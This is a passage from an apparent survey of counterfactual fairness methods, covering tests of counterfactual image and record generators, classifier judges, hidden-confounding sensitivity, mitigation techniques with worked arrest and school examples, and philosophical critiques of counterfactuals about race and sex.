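Monteiro and colleagues tried two deliberately bad programs on coloured handwritten digits. One returned the image untouched, so it scored perfectly on composition and reversibility but showed the requested digit only 10.5% of the time, about chance. The other was an autoencoder without its encoder, so it drew a new digit from random noise. It showed the requested digit 97.1% of the time, but its composition distance was 19.0, compared with 6.0 for the same model with its encoder.

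Repeating a test can reveal damage that builds up gradually. After ten requests to change nothing, the complete autoencoder's output had drifted a distance of 17.4 from the original, almost as far as a random digit.

Improving one score can also worsen another. With one model of celebrity faces, the researchers could choose how many of the 42 noise variables to infer from the original photograph. Inferring all 42 gave a composition distance of 3.7 and an effectiveness score for smiling of 0.85 out of 1. Inferring only eight raised effectiveness to 0.93 but worsened the distance to 20.9. A developer who reports only one score can therefore choose the setting that favors that score.

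Not every test suits every model. Reversibility assumes that only one noise value fits each image, which is hard to establish for real data. Xia and colleagues do not report composition for factored guidance because they consider it ill-defined for guided diffusion models.

A wrong causal model can pass all three tests perfectly. In the arrest example with selection, the learned equation is X = U + A, but the true equation is X = U + 2A. For the person with A = 1 and five arrests, the learned equation returns five when no change is requested. Switching the group gives four arrests, although the correct counterfactual is three. The group still changes as requested, and switching back gives five again, so the model passes. Both coin models pass as well. The tests can show that a program computes the counterfactuals of some causal model, but not that the model is the right one.

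Another check tests whether the noise is independent of the recorded attributes, as most of these models assume. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict a patient's sex from the noise inferred from an X-ray. The AUC was 76% for one version of their own model and 83% for the flow model of De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, both well above chance. The noise therefore still contained some information about the patient's sex, which the generator can carry over into an image that is supposed to show the other sex.

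Passing this check doesn't confirm the assumption either. In the arrest example, the inferred noise averages 3 in both groups, so it looks independent of group membership, but the real noise averages 3 in one group and 2 in the other.

### Classifiers as judges

The effectiveness test needs something to read the attribute from the generated image. Researchers call a classifier used for this a pseudo-oracle, because it stands in for an oracle that would always be right. Many of the image results in earlier sections depend on one.

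A pseudo-oracle can fail in the same way as the generator it evaluates if both learned from the same biased data. In one of Monteiro and colleagues' datasets, each digit had its own range of colours, except in 1% of images, where the colours were random. Suppose a generator trained on these images is asked to turn a 3 into a 7 and changes only the colour. A pseudo-oracle that has learned to recognise digits by colour will label the image a 7, and the edit will pass the test.

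A pseudo-oracle trained on this dataset recognised 90.7% of the digits in unbiased test images, compared with 99.2% for one trained on unbiased images. Resampling the training data so that colour no longer predicted the digit raised accuracy to 96.7%. Using the less accurate pseudo-oracles changed the ranking of the generators only slightly. Resampling needs at least a few examples of each combination of digit and colour, so it cannot help if, for example, no 3 appears in the colour of a 7.

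Chest X-rays contain a similar shortcut. The direction in which the rays pass through the chest correlates with disease, so Xing and colleagues trained a separate effusion classifier for each direction. They also used six publicly available classifiers to test the same counterfactuals, in which their generator was supposed to add or remove an effusion. The measured success rate ranged from 32.0% to 47.2% across the classifiers. The generators ranked in nearly the same order with every classifier, so a pseudo-oracle seems more reliable for comparing generators than for measuring how good one is. The researchers could check this only for effusion.

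Classifiers can agree that a counterfactual succeeded even when it is flawed. All six, for example, would count an exaggerated effusion as a success. The highest success rate, 63% to 77%, came from a hierarchical autoencoder that the researchers had fine-tuned with guidance from classifiers. In the X-ray experiments described earlier, this kind of training exaggerated both the requested change and other attributes.

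Xing and colleagues also tested a complete audit on classifiers with a planted fault. They trained effusion classifiers on images in which the direction of the X-ray predicted the disease to varying degrees. They then changed the direction in the test images and counted how many predictions changed. When the ill patients were split about evenly between the two directions, 7% of predictions changed, compared with 59% when 95% of the ill patients had X-rays in one direction. Harmless edits, such as mirroring the image, produced no such rise, so the audit was responding to the planted fault and not to editing in general.

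### Simulated scans with known answers

An auditor who simulates the data knows the true counterfactual and can compare the generated image with it directly. Stanley and colleagues simulated 2,002 subjects using a program that deforms a standard brain scan. They made two scans for each subject, identical except that one had a small deformation in the right postcentral gyrus. The generator had to add this deformation to the scan that lacked it, and the other scan was the correct answer.

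Let z be the pixel-by-pixel difference between the two true scans, and z̃ the difference between the original and the generated scan. The researchers calculate effectiveness (E) and amplification (A) as

E = (z̃ · z) / ‖z‖²

A = √(‖z̃‖² − (E‖z‖)²)

The dot means multiplying the two differences pixel by pixel and adding up the results. ‖z‖ is the length of z, the square root of the sum of its squared values. E is the share of the correct change that the generator made, and A is the size of everything else it changed.

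In an example with a two-pixel image, the correct change brightens the first pixel by 4 and leaves the second alone, so z = (4, 0). The generator brightens the first by 3 and the second by 2, so z̃ = (3, 2). Then E = 12/16 = 0.75 and A = √(13 − 9) = 2. An untouched image would have E = 0 and A = 0, so a generator cannot score well by doing nothing. A change of (6, 0) would have E = 1.5 and A = 0, because it overdoes the requested change but alters nothing else.

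The formulas assume that unwanted changes are at right angles to the correct one. If a generator makes an unwanted change to the same pixels as the correct change, the formulas can count part of it as effectiveness.

Stanley and colleagues compared two generators, a normalizing flow called MACAW and the hierarchical autoencoder of De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues. They also trained a pseudo-oracle to detect the deformation. It did so in all of the true scans, 98.0% of MACAW's and 83.9% of the autoencoder's.

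The direct comparison reversed this ranking. The autoencoder's effectiveness was mostly close to 1, while MACAW's varied more, and MACAW also changed more of the rest of the image. In one example, MACAW had an effectiveness of 0.895 and an amplification of 2.24, compared with 0.994 and 1.31 for the autoencoder. The pseudo-oracle passed MACAW scans with high amplification and failed some autoencoder scans with an effectiveness of about 1, so a developer who relied on it would have picked the worse generator.

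Both generators also did worse on unusual brains. MACAW made more unwanted changes to them, perhaps because its training data contained few of them, and the autoencoder tended to make less of the requested change. If the same happens with real data, patients from a small group will get worse counterfactuals than others, and an auditor could mistake this difference for bias in the diagnostic model.

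### What a simulation assumes

The experiment leaves out the hardest problems. Stanley and colleagues gave both generators the correct causal graph, so the scores do not show how the generators would perform with a wrong one. The deformation affects one small area, whereas a patient's age or sex can affect the whole image. They acknowledge that a generator might perform differently on other kinds of scan, and suggest also testing against real scans that approximate a known answer, such as scans of the same person taken on several machines or over several years.

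Ibrahim and colleagues also relied on simulated data, a set of coloured digits, to get exact scores. They calculated each result's probability under the true equations, and used classifiers trained on unbiased images to judge colours and digits. They note that real medical data cannot be scored this way.

Even a "known" answer can depend on an assumption that the data do not support. *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* (2026) reports that RealCause, a benchmark for estimating treatment effects, draws each person's actual and counterfactual outcomes independently. In the coin example, independent draws would make the decision depend on group membership for half the people, although the data are consistent with any share. A generator could therefore fail the benchmark just because it makes a different assumption about individuals.

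The paper also varies the average effect in one benchmark, setting it to −2, 0 and +2, because an average effect of zero rewards models that predict no effect. In a fairness audit, a benchmark with zero average effect would favour generators that tend to find no unfairness.

### How much hidden confounding would it take?

Simulated data cannot reveal what the real records leave out. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, therefore calculate how unfair a supposedly fair predictor could be if a confounder is missing. One of their examples uses the law-school data. They assume that race influences both earlier grades and LSAT scores, and that earlier grades influence LSAT scores. A hidden factor, such as good teaching, might raise both and so make their noise terms correlated. The analysis has four steps:

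1. Fit a causal model with independent noise terms, and build a predictor Ŷ that uses only the inferred noise.
2. Fit a second causal model to the same data with the correlation between the noise terms fixed at a chosen value p.
3. Use the second model to generate each student's record with a different race.
4. Give the predictor both the actual and the counterfactual record, and average the squared differences between its predictions:

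Unfairness = (1/n) Σ (Ŷᵢ − Ŷᵢ′)²

Here n is the number of students, and Ŷᵢ and Ŷᵢ′ are the two predictions for student i. The records don't determine p, so the analyst repeats the calculation for many values of p and asks experts which are plausible. With more than two features, the program searches for the worst combination of correlations below a chosen limit.

In the law-school data, unfairness jumped as p rose from 0 to about 0.1, grew slowly after that, and jumped again once p passed 0.9. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that slightly wrong equations caused the first jump and numerical instability caused the second. Unfairness followed a similar pattern in a 2014 survey of staff in the UK's National Health Service, used to predict health from three measures of satisfaction at work.

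In both datasets and at every level of confounding, the supposedly fair predictor had a lower unfairness score than two standard predictors, one using all the features and the other leaving out race. Kilbertus and colleagues conclude that fair predictors lose less fairness than standard ones even when confounding is strong.

The comparison uses a different measure for each kind of predictor. The researchers scored the fair predictor by how much its output changed with race, but the standard predictors by how far their outputs were from the fair predictor's on the actual records. A standard predictor can differ from the fair one because it uses more information about the student, even if little of the difference has to do with race.

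As Schröder and colleagues point out, the analysis also leaves out hidden confounding between a feature and the sensitive attribute. It allows hidden confounding only between features, so it would miss the hidden poverty in the arrest example, which segregation had linked to group membership. If all the equations are linear, the confounding it does allow has no effect on the counterfactuals, because the data already determine the total effect of race on each feature. A reassuring result is therefore weak evidence about the confounders that matter most for race.

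Schröder and colleagues' method covers such confounders up to a chosen strength. *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2024) derives bounds on inequity without limiting the confounders' strength, but it requires records from before and after a treatment became available. The earlier records show how patients fared when nobody could get the treatment, so doctors' later choices about whom to treat cannot distort them.

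### Repeating the audit with many graphs

Kilbertus and colleagues keep the causal graph fixed and vary the hidden correlations. Valério and colleagues vary the graph instead, repeating the audit with every graph that their algorithm finds in resampled data. They report the positive switch rate, which is the share of people with a negative prediction who would get a positive one if their sensitive attribute were different. They also report the negative switch rate, which is the share of people with a positive prediction who would get a negative one.

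In the two-feature simulation described earlier, the positive switch rate depended heavily on what the researchers told the algorithm in advance. These are the results for logistic regression when the attribute changed from 0 to 1:

| What the researchers told the algorithm | Positive switch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.5% | 0 to 60.0% |
| Neither feature influences the attribute | 57.9% | 50.0 to 66.7% |
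| The attribute does not influence the first feature | 0.4% | 0 to 6.7% |

With no background knowledge, the interval is wide, so the auditor can see that the data are not enough to answer the question. The other two results look precise but contradict each other.

The researchers then trained three classifiers on ProPublica's data to predict whether a defendant would reoffend, without using race as an input. They set the algorithm to assume that race, age and sex do not influence one another and that no other variable influences them. The table gives the switch rates for each classifier. The random forest and gradient boosting classifiers both combine many decision trees.

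| Classifier | White defendants predicted not to reoffend who would switch if Black | Black defendants predicted to reoffend who would switch if white |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 42.2% | 37.2% |
| Gradient boosting | 28.8% | 28.2% |
| Logistic regression | 26.5% | 39.1% |

No interval was more than 5 percentage points wide. Yet Rho and colleagues, using data on the same COMPAS scores, had found that changing a defendant's race would not change the score. The two teams audited different programs, but their different assumptions could also explain the contrast. Unlike Rho and colleagues, Valério and colleagues assume no hidden common causes, so their method treats a link between race and prior offences as an effect of race. A narrow interval means that the graphs give similar estimates, but they can all be wrong in the same way.

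The audit of the Adult census data shows the same danger. Without background knowledge, it suggested no discrimination by sex, but with high uncertainty. When the researchers specified which variables come first, it found with high confidence that the classifiers were unfair to women. But the uncertainty of the graph downstream of sex rose from 0.65 to 0.76, on a scale where 0 means each arrow is either always present or always absent and 1 means each is as uncertain as a coin flip.

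The algorithm also assumes no selection bias, but Fawkes and colleagues had shown that, for this dataset, selection prevents the usual causal models from giving correct counterfactuals about sex. The classifiers may well be unfair to women, but the narrow intervals don't include the error from selection.

### A practical order of checks

A failure in a cheap check can make an expensive one pointless. A hospital that wants to test an X-ray model for racial bias, or a court that wants to test a risk score, could work in this order:

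1. Compare the people in the records with the population. The hospital needs admission rates for each group, and the court needs figures on whom the police stop and arrest. The result is a statement of who is missing and whether that depends on race.
2. Run the consistency tests. The hospital should report all three scores at the same settings, separately for each patient group. A court whose equations relate a few numbers and can be inverted exactly will pass composition and reversibility automatically, so it learns little from them.
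3. Judge generated images with several classifiers, trained on data in which the attributes are as independent as possible. The hospital should report the range of results, and compare the attributes that should not have changed with those in the original scans. Simulated scans can show where in the image a generator fails.
4. Plant a bias of known size in a copy of the program and see whether the audit finds it. The hospital can train a copy on deliberately unbalanced scans, and the court can add a fixed penalty to one group's scores. The result is the smallest bias that the audit can detect, along with the rate of false alarms from harmless edits.
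5. Repeat the audit with different causal graphs and strengths of hidden confounding. The court should include at least one graph in which race influences prior offences and one in which a hidden cause influences both. It should report the full range of switch rates and name the assumption that changes them most.

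## Which mitigations work, and under what assumptions?

To remove unfairness that an audit has found, a developer can change the training data, the way the predictor learns, its output or the signals inside the network. Almost all of these methods use generated counterfactuals, and their guarantees hold only if the counterfactuals are correct. Several methods have done well on simulated people, whose true counterfactuals the researchers knew. On real data, researchers have mostly measured fairness with the same model they used to make the correction.

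### Changing the data

The owner of a dataset can correct it before release, so that later users get fair predictors without having to think about fairness. Van Breugel, Kyono and colleagues, in *DECAF*, do this with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator makes records and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. The method has three steps:

1. Train a separate generator for each variable. Each one receives the variable's direct causes and some random noise, so together they build a record in the order of the causal graph.
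2. Choose a definition of fairness, which determines the arrows to cut.
3. Generate new records. Wherever the developer has cut an arrow, the generator receives a substitute value for that cause.

If the developer cuts the causal arrow from sex to job offers, the program can generate every offer as if the applicant were a man, while the records still list women as women. The developer can cut other arrows later without retraining the program.

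The method offers three definitions of fairness. The weakest forbids only the direct use of the sensitive attribute, and the strictest is demographic parity. Conditional fairness falls between them and requires equal predictions only among people who match on an accepted explanatory factor, such as the department they applied to at Berkeley. The paper abbreviates conditional fairness to "CF", which elsewhere usually stands for counterfactual fairness.

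For demographic parity, the developer removes every arrow in the causal graph between the outcome and any variable that predicts it and is correlated with the protected attribute. The most accurate possible model trained on the synthetic data then ignores those variables, so it stays fair when applied to real people. It also uses no descendants of the attribute, so it is counterfactually fair if the graph is correct. A less accurate model does not have these guarantees and may be unfair.

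Van Breugel and colleagues tested the method on the Adult census data, with sex as the attribute and high income as the outcome. They trained predictors on synthetic records and measured how often the predictions differed, in percentage points.

| Training data | AUC | Difference when only the recorded sex changes | Difference between men and women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | 80.7 | 11.6 | 18.0 |
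| Synthetic, no arrows cut | 78.1 | 15.2 | 19.8 |
| Synthetic, no direct use of sex | 76.5 | 0.4 | 5.4 |
| Synthetic, conditional fairness | 76.9 | 0.3 | 3.9 |
| Synthetic, demographic parity | 67.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Neither fairness measure needs a causal model, so a wrong graph cannot make the results look better than they are. But neither measures counterfactual fairness, because the first is a deterministic edit and the second compares group averages. The graph came from an algorithm in an earlier study. Van Breugel and colleagues point out that demographic parity requires only some of the graph's independence statements to be right, while counterfactual definitions also require the right arrow directions and a correction for hidden confounders, which often cannot be made.

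Abroshan, Khalili and Elliott, in *Counterfactual Fairness in Synthetic Data Generation*, aim at counterfactual fairness directly. Their generator turns random noise u and an attribute a into a person's features and outcome. During training, the program generates each fictional person's outcome in both groups from the same noise, and adds a penalty for any difference:

λ [Y(u, a) − Y(u, a′)]²

The weight λ sets how much fairness counts relative to realism. If the penalty reaches zero, outcomes are counterfactually fair for the people in the synthetic data. The paper also examines how fairness carries over to a predictor applied to real people, but proves the transfer only for demographic parity.

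On the law-school data, the error in predicted grades was 0.256 for a predictor trained on real records and between 0.259 and 0.263 for the new predictor, depending on λ. To check fairness, Abroshan and colleagues fitted a separate linear causal model to the real data and used it to change white students' race to Black or Asian. Changing race to Black shifted the new predictor's grades less than those of the standard predictors. For the change to Asian, a predictor that left out race and sex did about as well as the new one. This is a better test than most because it uses a separate model, although that model assumes the same causal graph.

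### Penalising unfair predictions during training

A developer who keeps the real data can add the penalty to the predictor's own training. The program then minimises

prediction error + λ × average of [h(x) − h(x′)]²

where h is the predictor, x the actual record and x′ its generated counterfactual. A very large λ pushes the predictor towards giving everyone the same score.

Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma (2020), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*, applied such a penalty to a classifier that labels celebrity photographs as attractive or not. Their generator never reproduces a photograph perfectly, so they compared each counterfactual with the generator's reconstruction of the original. Otherwise the classifier might have reacted to flaws in the generated image.

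Before the penalty was added, changing a face to black hair and pale skin flipped 18% of the labels, and 94% of those flips were from unattractive to attractive. Bias is the share of labels that flip from unattractive to attractive minus the share that flip the other way. With pale skin, the penalty reduced bias from 0.159 to 0.032 for black hair and from 0.154 to 0.012 for brown hair. Accuracy fell from 82.6% to 82.3%.

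Label flips in opposite directions cancel out in the bias score. Brightening the photographs flipped 19% of the labels, slightly more than the change to black hair and pale skin did, but the score was almost zero. The classifier could therefore still treat many individuals differently after the correction. Dash and colleagues' method also requires knowing the causal graph, and they call it an early prototype that is not suitable for deployment.

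Such a penalty could do harm with medical images. If changing the patient's race in an image also enlarges a pleural effusion, the penalty trains the diagnostic model to give the same answer for a small effusion and a large one. The model would become less sensitive to the disease while its fairness score improved. Soft labels or factored guidance would reduce this risk.

### Guarding against the wrong counterfactual

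The GAN-based predictor of Ma and colleagues, introduced in the discussion of invertible models, comes with a guarantee. The analyst sorts the features into mediators, which the sensitive attribute may influence, and covariates, which it does not. She need not know how the mediators influence one another. The training then has two stages:

1. A generator receives a person's covariates, attribute and mediators, and produces the mediators that the person would have had in the other group. A discriminator sees both sets and tries to guess which is real.
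2. The predictor learns with the penalty above. The researchers train ten generators and, at each step, apply the largest of the ten penalties.

Let C be the most that a prediction can change when the mediators change by one unit. The guarantee is then

average squared gap ≤ 2 × penalty + 2C² × generator's average squared error

where the gap on the left is the true one. The published version omits the factors of 2 and the square on C, but the argument is the same. Training lowers the first term. The second depends on the unknown true counterfactuals, and a developer can ignore it only if at least one generator has learned them.

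Ma and colleagues prove that a generator can do this, up to the mirror-image ambiguity described earlier, when there is a single continuous mediator and no hidden confounding. With several mediators there are infinitely many candidates, and ten generators may all miss the right one. Both of their real datasets have several mediators, many of them categorical.

In simulations, the squared error of the generated mediators was only 5% to 14% of the squared distance between the actual and true counterfactual mediators. This was an easy test because the researchers added so little noise to the mediators that a person's covariates and group almost determined them. A generator could therefore come close without learning anything else about the individual. So little noise also makes the two mirror-image solutions nearly the same.

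The recidivism case study compares the new predictor with COMPAS, using arrests over the following two years as the outcome. Accuracy rose from 66.4% to 67.5%. The false positive rate for Black defendants fell from 42.0% to 35.2%, while the false negative rate rose from 26.9% to 30.3%. Most of the Black defendants whose predictions changed had middling COMPAS scores of 4 or 5, or few prior charges.

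This is weak evidence that the penalty made the predictions fairer. Any predictor that flags fewer people tends to have fewer false positives and more false negatives. The comparison omits error rates for white defendants, so the racial gap may not have narrowed. The new predictor also learned from the same county's arrests, so the natural comparison would be the same network trained without the penalty.

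Kher and colleagues use neural causal models to try to improve both the counterfactuals and the penalty. Their penalty is zero only if the distributions of predictions are identical, as counterfactual fairness requires. Comparing averages would not be enough, because two bell curves can have the same average but different widths. They also train the generator so that, if it moves everyone to one group, the resulting records resemble that group's real records.

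The tests used simulated insurance records and real crime statistics with 121 features. The new penalty balanced accuracy and fairness better than an older one, but both were tested with the paper's own generator. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether that generator produced better counterfactuals.

Their optional rule that keeps counterfactuals close to the recorded facts can hide unfairness from the penalty, just as it can from a test.

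### Averaging the features

A penalty reduces the gap but rarely removes it. The method in *Counterfactually Fair Representation* (Zuo, Khalili and Zhang, 2023) removes it by construction. It infers a person's noise, generates their counterfactual features, and averages these with the actual ones. The predictor receives only the average and the noise. In the arrest example, where X = U + 2A, someone with five arrests in group 1 would have three in group 0. In either group, the predictor receives an average of 4 and a noise value of 3, so its output is the same.

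If the causal model is exactly right, the average adds no information beyond the noise, because the noise determines both versions of the record. In this example, the average is always U + 1. Any gain in accuracy over a predictor that uses only the noise must come from imperfectly inferred noise or from a predictor too simple to use the noise well. Both are likely in the experiments, which used autoencoders to infer the noise and simple linear or logistic regression to predict.

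The table gives one set of results for the Adult data. Unfairness is the average change in the prediction when the learned causal model changes a person's sex.

| Method | Accuracy | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 81.7% | 0.229 |
| Adding counterfactual records | 80.5% | 0.185 |
| Penalty | 79.1% | 0.082 |
| Averaged features | 79.3% | 0.016 |
| Noise and non-descendants only | 78.6% | 0 by construction |

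Adding counterfactual records helped little because each came with the income the model predicted for the other sex, so the predictor learned the same effect of sex from them as from the real records. In the chest X-ray experiments, by contrast, developers chose the synthetic scans to break a false link between sex and disease.

On the law-school data, the averaged features worked less well. They reduced unfairness from 0.135 to 0.066 with one autoencoder, but only from 0.134 to 0.108 with another, where the simple penalty did slightly better at 0.099. The guarantee assumes a known causal model, but Zuo and colleagues acknowledge that several causal models can fit the same data. An autoencoder also probably infers somewhat different noise from a record than from its counterfactual.

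### Averaging the predictions

A developer can also leave the original predictor alone and correct its output. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, average its predictions for the actual and the counterfactual record, weighted by the size of each group:

fair prediction = P(A = a) × h(x, a) + P(A = a′) × h(x′, a′)

Suppose the groups are equally large and the original score is 0.1X. The person with five arrests scores 0.5 and would score 0.3 in the other group. The fair score is the average, 0.4, in both groups. If group 1 made up only 20% of the population, the fair score would be 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.34.

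If the counterfactuals are correct, averaging the original predictor's outputs gives a fair result, however bad that predictor is. If that predictor is also the most accurate one possible, the average is the most accurate predictor that satisfies counterfactual fairness. The proof assumes that the noise is independent of the group and that the features determine the noise once the group is known. It covers squared error and the usual classification loss.

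If the generated features are off by at most ε, and the prediction changes by at most L per unit change in the features, the remaining unfairness is at most Lε. A developer can estimate L from the predictor, but usually cannot measure ε.

A cheaper kind of averaging uses deterministic edits, so it removes only the direct use of race or sex.

Zhou and colleagues first tested their method on simulated data. Given the true counterfactuals, it removed all unfairness and had the lowest error of the fair methods. When they added random errors to the counterfactuals, every method became less fair, but averaging the predictions still did best.

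They then trained a generative model on the law-school data and used it to simulate students. They knew these students' counterfactuals but hid them from the methods being compared. They improved the original predictor by also training it on estimated counterfactual records, each labeled with the student's actual grade. The unsuccessful augmentation above instead gave each counterfactual record a new outcome. At the same level of unfairness, the improved predictor had a lower error than averaging the features or predicting from the noise alone. But the known counterfactuals came from a learned model, so although they are correct for the simulated students, they may be wrong for real ones.

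### Steering inside the network

The activation-steering framework mentioned in the section on medicine shifts a network's internal signals while it makes a prediction, guided by counterfactual records from a language model. Its researchers say the result depends on the assumed causal model. If the language model changes a patient's race but wrongly leaves their access to care unchanged, the developer can't learn from the records how to remove the effect that race has through access to care.

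### What counterfactual fairness costs

Zhou and colleagues also calculate the smallest loss of accuracy that any method must accept. Under their assumptions, perfect counterfactual fairness raises the squared error by at least

p(1 − p) × average of [E(Y | U, A = 1) − E(Y | U, A = 0)]²

where p is the share of people in group 1. The bracket contains the effect of group membership on the outcome for people with the same noise. If the expected outcome is 0.1X in the arrest example, this effect is 0.2 for everyone. With equal groups, the cost is 0.25 × 0.2² = 0.01. For classification, the cost is the amount of information that the group gives about the outcome once the noise is known.

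Fairness therefore doesn't reduce accuracy if group membership has no effect on the recorded outcome. Otherwise, the reduction in accuracy grows with the square of that effect. As in the law-school experiment, part of this reduction may not be a real loss if the recorded outcome is biased.

Van Breugel and colleagues tested what happens when only the training data is biased. They took real credit decisions and changed approvals to refusals for one ethnic group, with a probability they varied from 0 to 1. They then trained predictors on synthetic versions of this data and tested them on the original decisions. When the synthetic data preserved the added bias, predictors became less accurate as the bias increased. Removing the causal arrow from ethnicity to approval largely prevented this loss. Correcting for bias can therefore improve accuracy when the test outcomes do not share that bias.

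The table compares the methods. The accuracy figures come from different tasks and different levels of fairness, so they don't rank the methods.

| Method | Who supplies the causal graph | What must be identifiable | Accuracy cost | Counterfactuals used in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting arrows in synthetic data | Analyst or algorithm | Which variables are independent | AUC 78.1 to 67.2 for demographic parity | None |
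| Penalising synthetic outcomes | Analyst | Counterfactual outcomes | Error 0.256 to at most 0.263 | From a separate model |
| Penalty for edited faces | Analyst | Counterfactual images | Accuracy 82.6% to 82.3% | The method's own |
| Penalty with ten generators | Analyst, who only sorts the features | Counterfactual mediators | No comparison without the penalty for COMPAS | Known in simulations, its own on Adult |
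| Neural causal model | Analyst | Counterfactual features | Depends on λ | The method's own |
| Averaged features | Analyst | Noise and counterfactual features | Accuracy 81.7% to 79.3% on Adult | The method's own |
| Averaged predictions | Analyst | Counterfactual features | The minimum, if the original predictor is optimal | Known, from simulations |

### Does a lower unfairness score show that a method worked?

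A drop in measured unfairness, which papers often cite as evidence that a method is fair, does not show this if researchers use the same causal model to make the correction and to generate the test cases. The true unfairness may even have risen.

In the earlier example of people whom the police had stopped, an auditor who tested a score with the same model used to build it found no unfairness, whatever effect b the model had learned. Suppose the developer now corrects the score 0.1X by averaging the predictions, with groups of equal size. The measured unfairness is again zero, but the true unfairness depends on b.

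| Learned effect b | Unfairness measured with the learned model | True unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 0.2 before, 0 after | 0.2 before, 0 after |
| 1 | 0.1 before, 0 after | 0.2 before, 0.1 after |
| −1 | 0.1 before, 0 after | 0.2 before, 0.3 after |

In the last row, the police have stopped members of group 1 on such weak grounds that group 1 averages one fewer arrest than group 0 in the dataset. The learned model therefore predicts that the person with five arrests would have had six in group 0, and the averaged score is (0.5 + 0.6)/2 = 0.55. This person would actually have had three arrests in group 0. From those three, the model would have predicted two in group 1, for a score of (0.3 + 0.2)/2 = 0.25. The true gap is 0.3, but the auditor's measure has fallen to zero.

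Such a reversal could happen with real data. In the intensive-care records described earlier, belonging to a minority seemed to protect patients. A developer who tried to correct a risk score with a model of those records could therefore increase the minority's disadvantage.

Training several generators doesn't solve this problem. Ma and colleagues train all ten of their generators on the same records and assume no hidden confounding, so in this example the generators would all learn roughly the same wrong effect. A wrong causal graph can also cause errors in both the correction and the test.

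The fall from 0.229 to 0.016 on the Adult data therefore shows that Zuo and colleagues' predictions depend little on the effect of sex that their autoencoder learned. It provides little evidence about the true effect, especially given the selection bias in this dataset. The same limitation applies to the edited faces and to Ma and colleagues' fairness results on Adult.

A poor score on such a test is more informative. With one of the law-school autoencoders, averaging the features left most of the unfairness in place, so the method was inadequate even if that autoencoder modeled the students accurately.

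A developer can learn more from a good score by testing the correction with causal models other than the one used to produce it, including at least one in which the sensitive attribute has the opposite effect.

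## Does it make sense to ask what someone would be like with a different race or sex?

All the methods in the previous sections treat race or sex as a variable that a program can change, and use the causal model to work out what the rest of the person would be like. Some philosophers and legal scholars think this approach rests on a mistaken idea of what race and sex are. If they are right, better data or a better generator would not fix the problem.

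### Race as more than a switch

*Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) starts from the constructivist theory of race, which holds that race consists of social relations and meanings rather than biological divisions. In this theory, slavery, colonisation, immigration law and segregation created racial categories and turned certain physical features into signs of a person's place in society.

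To change only a person's race, a researcher would have to remove its influence on the person's medical care, neighbourhood and schooling. That would leave only a physical marker such as skin colour, with no more social meaning than freckles. Kohler-Hausmann compares this to measuring the effect of a country being Germany instead of Uruguay, where nothing would be left to change once history, language and institutions were removed.

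Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, make the same objection to causal graphs, which rely on modularity, the assumption that one mechanism can change while the others stay the same. The usual graph for the Berkeley admissions has an arrow from sex to department choice and another from sex to admission, as though sex existed separately from both. But they argue that part of what it means to be a man or a woman is that society associates mathematics with men. If as many women as men applied to study mathematics, sex would have a different meaning, and we could not assume that it would still affect admission in the same way.

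Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use religion as an analogy. Attending Sunday Mass is part of what Catholicism is, a relation that philosophers call constitutive. An arrow from being Catholic to attending Mass in a causal diagram wrongly implies that all Catholics could go to a synagogue on Saturdays instead and Catholicism would otherwise stay the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that some Catholics never go to Mass and that a researcher could show an employer such a person's file. But they deny that the employer's reaction would isolate the effect of being Catholic from that of Mass, because Mass still shapes what "Catholic" means.

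They also argue that a causal graph hides what makes discrimination wrong. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes acts irrationally, but discrimination law does not exist to prevent this kind of wrong, because earlobes have no social meaning. That would change if society also steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics. The effects of sex on careers and department choice, which causal analysts class as indirect, are therefore part of the reason a direct effect of sex counts as discrimination.

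### One school record, three answers

Suppose a program scores job applicants without seeing their race. It gives 60 points for a diploma from a well-funded school and 50 for one from a poorly funded school. Poorly funded schools teach 80% of Black students and 20% of white students. A Black applicant from a poorly funded school gets 50 points, and an auditor asks what the score would have been if the applicant were white.

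| How the auditor treats the school | What changes | Score if white |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to race | Recorded race only | 50 |
| Effect of race | Race, and perhaps the school | 57.5 on average |
| Part of race | Race cannot change separately from schooling | No single answer |

The second row assumes that nothing confounds race and schooling, and that being Black never gets anyone into a better-funded school. Under these assumptions, the same arithmetic as in the earlier example of high-risk flags gives the applicant a 75% chance of 10 more points. The whole effect is indirect, through schooling, so an auditor who accepts that route can still pass the program.

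If schooling is part of race, the auditor can no longer separate a direct effect of race from an indirect one. Deducting 10 points for a poorly funded school then treats people according to race, even though race is not an input to the program. The auditor has to decide whether an employer may fairly make that deduction, and cannot work this out from the causal model.

Even giving both applicants "the same" school record is difficult. Kohler-Hausmann points out that an employer may value a high-school diploma differently if the applicant is Black, because segregation and neglect have left many Black neighbourhoods with worse schools. A researcher could give both applicants a diploma from a mostly white school, or from an integrated one, or add a test score. Each choice creates a different comparison, and the researcher needs to know how race works in the city being studied to choose among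 them.

### Who decides what stays fixed?

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, apply the philosophy of counterfactuals to this problem. According to a theory by David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, "if Nora had not been Latina, she would have been admitted" is true if she is admitted in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which she is not Latina. But similarity is vague. Nora's income and school could stay the same or change with her family's history. Lewis's rules for ranking worlds, such as avoiding large violations of the laws of nature, do not determine which of these worlds is closer.

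A causal model gives a definite answer because its equations determine what else changes when race or sex does. But people choose those equations, and Kasirzadeh and Smart argue that they may choose differently because they see society from different positions. They want developers to state what they take race to be, whom they consulted about it, and what justifies keeping almost everything else about a person the same.

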